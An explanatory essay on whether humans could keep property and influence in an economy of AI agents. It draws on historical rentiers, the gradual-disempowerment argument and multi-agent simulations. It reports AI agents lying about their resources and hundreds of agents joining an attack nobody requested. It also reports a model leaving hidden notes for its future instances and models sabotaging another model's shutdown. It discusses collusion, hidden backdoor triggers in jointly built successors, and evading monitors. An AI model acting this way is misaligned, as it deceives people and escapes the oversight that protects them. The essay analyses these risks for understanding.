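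Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to follow English family wealth from 1858 to 2012. They found that each generation kept roughly 70–75% of the previous generation's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 72%, a family a hundred times as rich as average would lose most of its advantage over five generations, but its descendants would still be about 2.4 times as rich as average. Looking only at surviving grand families makes wealth seem more lasting than it is, because families that lost everything no longer look like aristocrats. Tracking surnames partly corrects for this.

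### People as rentiers

All three groups lost power before they lost most of their income. Samurai lost their monopoly on arms in 1873 and their stipends in 1876. Indian princes gave up their states by about 1950 and lost their payments in 1971. British landowners lost their majority in the Commons in the 1880s, and heavy death duties followed a generation later. This is a small sample, but it suggests that rentiers may stay comfortable for years after losing the power that protected them.

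Hanson's case for living on savings, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, is that interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, savings worth two years of bare living costs grow tenfold in 47 years, and from then on the interest alone would cover those costs. Even a modest saver could therefore leave his grandchildren a secure income, provided that nobody takes the savings and living costs don't rise faster than prices in general.

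The second proviso depends on what AI systems want. Hanson points out that competition for scarce goods gets worse as two groups become more alike, so a person who loves sea views should hope his rich neighbours prefer mountains. AI systems may not care about sea views, but they might well want farmland for its energy.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of contracts for retirement and inheritance. Older generations could pay younger ones to keep up particular loyalties, and later generations would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that contract law as a whole would collapse. A reader replied that a little hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. Shares and land would survive inflation much better than cash and bonds, but in Japan inflation hurt people on fixed incomes even though the government was only trying to pay for a war.

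People who expect to live on government payments would be in the weakest position. Most people own little beyond a home and a pension, so if their work lost its value, they would probably depend on taxes paid by an AI economy. They would then be more like the samurai or the Indian princes, who received government payments, than like the Grosvenors, who owned land.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that starting with all the capital would keep people in control. He points to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. In his account, the new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners understood less well than farms. Nobody could buy a share of everything, because many of the fastest-growing businesses were new and needed little outside money. The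 people who ran a business also knew far more about it than its investors did.

If even a small part of new wealth goes to others, people's share of the total shrinks quickly. Suppose people own everything at first, and each time the economy doubles, their wealth grows by only 80%. After ten doublings they are 357 times as rich as before but own 35% of the total. After fifty doublings they own 0.5%.

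Hanson and Millidge could therefore both be right, since Hanson is mainly concerned with whether people can live well and Millidge with who is in charge. Millidge thinks many people might gain enormously while their share shrinks towards zero. The British case connects the two questions, because landowners lost political control before the taxes that broke up many estates.

His comparison is incomplete, however. Industrialists and workers grew richer relative to landowners because they kept part of what they earned, but AI agents keep nothing under present law. Even an independent AI system might earn very little, since anyone could make more copies to compete with it. If the law let only people own property, wealth would move from people to AI systems much more slowly, but it would still move from most people to the few who owned the best systems.

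### Ruin by taxation

Even when ownership is secure, the government can still tax what people own. Many economists favour taxes on land because they don't reduce the amount of land and they push owners to put it to its most valuable use. If that use is a data centre or a solar farm, a tax based on the land's value for that purpose could legally force people off land their families had owned for generations.

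Take again the hectare that feeds one person, and suppose that machines would pay the same rent for any hectare, so that his food costs at least that much. If the government takes a fraction *t* of the rent, a person who lives only on rent can afford to eat if

hectares owned ≥ 1/(1 − *t*)

At a tax rate of 50%, a landowner needs two hectares to pay for the food that grows on one, and at 90% he needs ten. These figures are the same whatever the rent. Growth that makes land more valuable doesn't help him, because it raises his income and his food bill together. He could gain from that growth if he also owned shares in the rest of the economy.

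The tax would fall equally on AI systems that owned land, so it would look fair and need not frighten them. Its effect on people would depend on who received the money. If the government shared it equally among people, almost everyone could eat. If it shared it equally among 10 billion people and 100 trillion AI systems, people would get about 0.01% of it. Spending it on power stations for AI systems would leave people with nothing.

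Regulation could have the same effect. The reader who warned Hanson about inflation also imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The systems would leave all property titles in place and subsidise everyone alive at the time who needed oxygen, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price.

Young workers could already vote to tax away the savings of the old. They mostly don't, because they expect to grow old themselves, care about their parents and would find it hard to organise. AI systems might fear becoming obsolete, as Assadi argues, which would give them a similar reason to protect the savings of those who no longer work. But they could exempt retired AI systems from a tax more easily than young people could exempt their future selves, and they may have no equivalent of parents.

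People could reduce the risk by holding many kinds of assets and by keeping the vote to themselves. A constitutional limit on taxes might help too, but India's princes had a tax exemption in the constitution, and Parliament repealed it once it had the votes.

### Losing influence without a fight

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to human wishes, and formal controls such as voting may gradually stop working.

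The effects would reinforce one another. Firms that replaced their workers would have more money to influence politics, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would depend less on its citizens. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which often have less need to answer to their people. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and so shape what people think of the change. None of these steps would have to be illegal or even unpopular. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence, and that some people might then be unable to get what they need to live.

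Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, objected that this seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user wants. People could then ask their own systems how to keep control and follow the advice. In Millidge's comparison, this would be as if the landowners who held half of the capital in 1800 also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

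That is a strong reply for people who own a lot. Landowners' loyal lawyers and stewards had no great advantage over the people working for factory owners. The reply is weaker for people with nothing to invest, and it doesn't remove the pressure of competition. A firm or state whose AI systems keep stopping to consult people may lose to one whose systems don't, even if every system is perfectly loyal. Everyone might prefer a slower pace and still be unable to agree on one. But the reply does show that the outcome depends heavily on how well developers can make AI systems do what people intend.

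Another difficulty is that people may not all lose influence together. If AI companies and governments keep control of loyal systems, a few people could become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. Everyone else might end up much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the remedy would be different because the danger would come from identifiable owners.

A 2026 economic model by Cai, Lu and colleagues supports the idea that an economy could stop depending on people without any hostility, and another from the same year, by Thompson, supports the view that being needed protects people. Neither model covers elections or culture, which are a large part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and no historical case shows all of these controls failing at once.

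Barnett accepts that people will probably lose most of their relative power, but denies that this has to be bad. He compares people to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who had different interests as individuals and often gained from industry even as their class declined. He also argues that advanced AI systems may have minds that matter morally. We let children grow up, become independent and take over from us, and he sees no good reason to refuse AI systems the same freedom merely because they aren't biological. But he wouldn't call it peaceful if AI systems heated the atmosphere until people died, or took all of humanity's wealth.

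Barnett's moral argument depends on whether AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter, which nobody knows how to establish. The comparison with aristocrats also makes the decline look safer than it may be. The people who replaced the aristocrats, unlike AI systems, needed food and breathable air, and an aristocrat's son could take a job in a bank or marry into a manufacturer's family. Barnett hopes people can merge with AI systems, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers, but that depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Even someone who shares his ethics would therefore have reason to want strong guarantees for people's property before giving up the power to enforce them.

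## Groups of AI agents: what has been observed and how they differ from people

The historical cases all involve people or their close relatives. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of AI agents into simulated villages, markets and towns to see how they treat each other. Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can plan and use tools. The stakes are imaginary and most of the groups are small, but the experiments show how actual AI systems behave when they have to share something.

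### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a game in which five AI agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If together they take 60 tons from a full lake, the remaining 40 double to 80, and the most they can take the next month without shrinking the stock further is 40. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake never recovers.

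Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on this game and two similar ones, about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for the full twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs. Many of the smaller models ruined it in the first month. The agents overused the resource less when they could talk to each other. They also did better when the instructions reminded them what would happen if everyone took too much, which suggests they failed more from poor foresight than from greed.

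After four agents had managed the resource for three months, a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. Its arrival cut the share of runs that lasted the full year from 53% to 33%. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

Those models are long out of date. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave eight newer models a harder version of the game, in which agents can make laws. An agent writes a law as a short computer program. The game tests the law and shows the other agents what it would do, and the law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings can't cover that.

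Lawmaking seemed to help when the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed only 35. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though this could be due to chance, since the difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake could yield only 28 units, enough for four agents. None of the 40 groups without laws avoided starvation, and only one group with laws did.

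The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it. Only 1.6% of expulsion laws passed when the preview named the agent who would have to leave. Rehm then put variants of one expulsion law to voters. They approved it 8% of the time if it named the agent to be expelled and took effect at once, and 55% of the time if it would expel someone only in a later crisis. The difference remained when voters were shown the full program, although most could describe the expulsion in their own words.

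This is only partly reassuring for people who might live among AI systems. The agents were reluctant to harm a particular member, but many accepted a general rule that would harm somebody later. A tax that eventually pushes people off their land is one such rule. The agents also favoured themselves. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% of the time when they named Qwen itself.

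More resources helped the groups more than stricter rules did. When groups began with 100 units in a common fund, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at greater length also saved 11 groups, but all of them survived by expelling at least one member. These results do not show that the agents have a settled character. In a separate test, changing one sentence in the instructions raised agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

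GovSim also leaves out most of the differences between agents that matter to the argument from trade. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that the five agents in a run are all instances of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses one model per group because differences in ability could themselves lead to leadership, deference or exploitation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which studies unequal power, points out that the agents in the original game also had equal rights to the resource. GovSim therefore provides evidence about whether near-equals can restrain themselves, but little about how strong agents treat weak ones.

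### A market and a town

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market from Microsoft in which agents have opposed interests. Some shop for customers and others sell for businesses, and they search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. In Microsoft's tests, the shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller gained more by answering quickly than by offering something better. The agents traded without violence because the market gave them no means of it, but the shopping agents didn't reliably get their customers a good deal.

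*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a bigger simulation, which put 100 agents in charge of a town's economy. The town was based on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts, bought food, ran some of the businesses and could set prices and wages. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks, and the longest lasted 26 weeks.

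Twelve times as many tourists brought 4.6 times as much revenue. About 1.5 times as many businesses made a sale, and each of these took in about three times as much. Wages hardly moved, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. The agents changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items. Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen days later those agents still had almost 97% of the money, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

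The argument from trade depends on AI systems noticing their interests and acting on them. These agents mostly didn't, at least in setting prices, since they used the pricing tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. That may be because the model was fairly small or because of how the simulation set its opening prices, and more capable agents might respond much more sharply. Even so, the town had a peaceful economy in which businesses kept nearly all the gains from growth.

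The choice of model had a large effect. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the main model with another, every outcome they measured changed, while removing the agents' memories had no detectable effect. The ranking of agents by wealth was almost the same after two weeks as at the start of the run but had changed considerably after 26 weeks, so a society of agents that looks stable for two weeks may just be slow to change.

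### Five small societies

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Emergence AI, compared models from different developers over a longer period, 15 real days. It ran five simulated worlds with ten agents each. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could talk, trade, write, propose laws and vote on them. They could also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings, though the rules forbade these acts. Agents that ran out of energy could die.

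| World | Agents alive at the end | Punches, thefts and arson | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 | 7 |

All the Grok agents died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive. The Gemini agents fought and burned buildings throughout, and all ten survived. The Claude agents committed no crimes and passed nearly every proposed law. But some told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down when, according to the records, they still had some.

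Hanson argued that it matters more whether robots obey the law than whether they share our values. In Emergence World, the agents had the same written rules, tools and starting resources, but their behaviour still depended mostly on the model. This seems to count against Hanson, because the differences came from training rather than the rules. But he could answer that the rules were weakly enforced, since the agents could vote to punish an offender but had no police or courts to do it for them. The experiment therefore shows that some AI systems obey weakly enforced rules and others don't, but not how the violent ones would behave under strict enforcement.

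The mixed world is the closest of the five to a society with many developers. Donmez (2026) says in a news report, *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, that the Claude agents there began to steal and coerce. The figures from Akkil and colleagues are much milder. The two Claude agents committed three offences in 8,168 actions, and two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences. The Grok agents committed offences in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with each other. Living with other models may have made the Claude agents behave slightly worse and the Grok agents much better, but the mixed world had only two or three agents of each model.

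Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and saw broadly the same behaviour, but the numbers they report come from a single run of each. They also used cheaper models than the developers' best. No people lived in these worlds, so the experiment tests whether AI systems can live with each other. An agent that never steals from its equals might still treat a helpless human owner differently.

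### In the open

A single experimenter controlled all these agents, even those from different developers. Thousands of separate owners set up agents and sent them to post and comment on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. The agents seemed to discuss their owners, invent a religion and propose private languages, and some readers took this as a sign that AI systems were organising themselves.

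People were much more involved in Moltbook than it appeared. They wrote their agents' instructions and could tell them what to post. The security firm Wiz found in February 2026 that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. It also found that the site did not check whether a poster was an AI, so a person could write a post and publish it as an agent's. Nobody can say how many of the striking posts came from agents acting on their own. Moltbook shows that agents with different owners can converse in public, but it is poor evidence that they would form an alliance.

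Better evidence of agents working together comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. No human had appointed a leader for it, so hundreds of agents can evidently organise a joint project that their owner did not ask for.

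The other 500 or so agents may have read the plan and refused, which would show that even agents from one developer don't automatically act together. Or they may never have seen the plan or been busy with something else, in which case their absence shows very little. The totals fit both explanations. Either way, the 500 didn't prevent the attack, which matters for anyone who hopes that AI systems will police one another.

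All 1,200 agents belonged to OpenAI and were working in the same test, so they had few of the conflicts of interest that agents of rival firms would have. The incident therefore doesn't show whether having many owners keeps AI systems from acting together.

### Copies and the trouble with counting

A million AI agents may be copies of three or four models, whereas a million people have separate minds and different upbringings. The number of owners can therefore be a misleading guide to how much the agents differ. If a thousand firms rent agents from the same developer, a single update can change how all those agents behave. Power could then become concentrated, as it did when a few Icelandic families acquired the chieftaincies, even if none of the firms sold anything.

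A society of AI copies might also look very peaceful for a long time and then fail all at once. Filan gives the example of 200 AI systems that each have a 0.5% chance of stealing from people. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one steals, but usually no more than one or two do, and the rest could stop them. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, they all decide the same way. The chance of any theft falls to 0.5%, but when it happens, all 200 steal together and nobody is left to enforce the law.

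Real copies fall between these extremes because their instructions and memories differ. In Emergence World's mixed society, two Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 offences, while a third agent on the same model committed three. But copies may also cooperate in ways that strangers would not. *An Economy of AI Agents* mentions a safety test in which a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

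AI agents are so easy to copy that some ordinary institutions stop working. In an assembly of ten agents that needs 70% of the votes to pass a law, a member that made twenty copies of itself would have 21 of the 30 votes, which is exactly 70%. Emergence World avoided this by requiring a vote before anyone could create a new agent. Copying can also weaken punishment, because fining or deleting one copy may not deter the others if they share its goals and it has nothing of its own to lose.

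The law would also have to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a man in 2030 who accepts an offer to speed up his home internet. His assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his house has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen, and all the agents involved might also count as one.

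Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying AI agents. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity singles out an AI actor that lasts over time and has coherent goals, so that a court can reward or punish it directly. They think both are necessary because the human owner often won't know what an agent is doing and can't always control it.

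Their solution is a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Every official act would need a digital certificate that identifies the company, so a court could trace the act to the owners. The AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use the certificate, for instance to spend up to a certain sum.

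The company's AI managers would then largely maintain its boundaries themselves. AI systems need money, energy and computing power for almost any goal. A manager that gave the certificate to an agent with different goals might lose all of these, so it would be careful about whom it trusted. Careless companies would go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to eventually behave like single agents with consistent goals, and to obey the law to protect their assets.

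This would help meet one of the conditions for peace, a shared law that can reach every party. It also fits Salib and Goldstein's larger proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights. But the plan solves the counting problem only for AI systems that need the company's assets more than secrecy. An AI system that can steal computing power has less reason to register. Companies with coherent goals would also be better at keeping agreements with each other, including agreements at people's expense.

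### When agents serve their owners

Economists expect large benefits if each agent faithfully does what its owner wants. According to *An Economy of AI Agents*, agents could search markets, compare prices and make purchases so cheaply that real markets would come closer to the textbook ideal, in which every profitable trade is made. More trade would also increase the potential losses from a war.

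The benefits of trade depend partly on how varied the agents are. No owner can describe all his preferences, so agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Independent mistakes cancel out in a large market, but if millions of agents run on the same model and all favour the same shop, prices stop reflecting what people want. Some agents are also much better at bargaining than others, so an owner who can afford only a weak one may get bad deals even when everyone trades honestly.

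Faithful agents can also make it harder to reach a deal. Suppose two owners can share a gain of 100 if they agree on how to divide it. Each has a reason to send an agent that can't accept less than 60, since the other side may then have to settle for 40. But if both do this, their demands add up to 120 and both get nothing. People have long used stubborn representatives, but few human negotiators will refuse a good deal forever, and an owner could set an AI agent to do so. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

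In other markets the agents may cooperate too well. Researchers have found that pricing programs that compete repeatedly can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Evidence of this comes from German petrol stations, which began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. One explanation is that the programs don't experiment enough. A program that cuts its price and happens to do badly may avoid price cuts from then on, and if its rivals do the same, prices stay high.

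The petrol station owners profit from this at drivers' expense. So perfectly loyal agents can still act together against a third party, and their owners have no reason to stop them. If the owners of AI systems stood to gain from taking other people's land, the agents' loyalty would not protect those people, just as it does not protect drivers. If the owners were states at war, loyal agents would fight for them.

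### Combining across owners

An alliance of AI systems against their owners, or against people in general, would be more dangerous. To form one, systems with different developers and goals would have to overcome their distrust of one another. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems could do this in ways that people can't, by examining one another's minds or by jointly building a successor that serves all their goals.

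In theory, examining each other could help agents keep the peace. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other. With the payoffs from Salib and Goldstein's game, each player gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. A player can submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical and attacks otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3,000. A player who switches to any other program is attacked and gets at most 1,000. So peace holds in a single round, without a court, a reputation or the prospect of future trade.

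Comparing programs in this way works best for exact copies. Two agents that run on the same model could perhaps confirm that they do fairly easily, even if they work for rival firms. Agents from different developers would have to understand what each other's programs do, which is very hard with current AI systems. A modern model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and even its developers mostly can't explain how these produce its behaviour. An agent would also need proof that the program it inspected is the one actually running. Developers guard their models as trade secrets, so they are unlikely to let a competitor's agent inspect them.

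If two AI systems build a successor together, one of them could hide a flaw in it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a secret trigger that no practical test will find. Suppose two AI systems of equal strength could build a successor that gives each of them 50 out of 100, while a war would give each 40. If there is a chance *c* that one system has planted a trigger that leaves the other with nothing, building the successor is worth 50 × (1 − *c*) to the other system. That is better than war if *c* is below 20%. But if the two could instead keep trading peacefully and expect 48 each, *c* would have to be below 4%, because a system with more to gain from peace needs more confidence that the successor is safe.

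Owners also make it harder for AI agents to conspire. A firm has good reason to read its agents' messages and look for signs that they are working for someone else, and it might use an AI system from another developer to monitor them. This is probably the best argument for having many different owners, because a conspiracy would have to escape many separate watchers, any of which could expose it. The watching AI systems would have to be loyal, though, and Rehm cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model.

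These obstacles are serious for an alliance in which AI systems pool their goals and trust each other completely. They matter less if the systems only have to agree to leave one another alone and not to defend people. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals who spied on one another and couldn't be sure of each other's intentions, but they still divided Poland. Each could see whether the others had kept to the agreed border. AI systems could similarly check who had taken which land without inspecting each other's programs.

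### What competition selects for

Even if the first AI agents were loyal and kind, later ones might not be. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will evolve much as living things do. Evolution requires only that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones and that some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three requirements because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and keep those that win customers.

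Hendrycks expects competition among firms and armies to favour selfish agents, meaning agents that promote their own spread at the expense of others, whatever they feel, if anything. An agent that deceives a regulator or ignores a costly safety rule may earn more than one that doesn't. Firms that refuse to use such agents will lose business to firms that do.

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose 1% of agents cut corners and their number grows 10% faster each month than that of honest agents. After *n* months,

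ratio of corner-cutters to honest agents = (1/99) × 1.1^*n*

The corner-cutters make up about half of all agents after four years and 99% after eight. This can happen without any firm wanting it, since each may only have replaced its agents with ones that seemed to do a better job.

*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes that reaches a more extreme conclusion. Its machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some are mutants that tend to multiply faster, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines produce only machines, and people consume nothing. As in the models of Neanderthal extinction, this result doesn't require any attack.

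One objection is that people do the selecting, which could make AI agents more loyal. Farmers have bred tamer cattle for thousands of years, and dogs have done very well by being friendly. Customers usually want a truthful assistant, and a firm whose agents cheat its own customers should lose them. The objection is strong when the buyer suffers from the agent's bad behaviour and can notice it, but weak when the harm falls on someone else, as with collusion on prices, or when AI systems do the choosing.

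Finding and removing corner-cutters can reverse the trend. If inspectors scrap one in ten of them every month, the corner-cutters' monthly advantage falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and they slowly die out. If inspectors scrap only one in twenty, the advantage is still 1.045, and the corner-cutters take over, but more slowly. Inspectors need to know which agents cut corners and find all their copies, so the dispute over how to count AI systems matters in practice.

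Selection need not make AI systems fight each other. Selfish agents may trade and keep contracts if cheating loses them business, and evolution has produced much cooperation among animals that are closely related or interact repeatedly. Hendrycks doubts that this would help people much, because copies of an AI system resemble each other far more than they resemble us, and a capable AI system will usually gain more from another AI system's favours than from ours. Competition could then produce agents that are very good at keeping the peace among themselves but have no reason to keep it with people.
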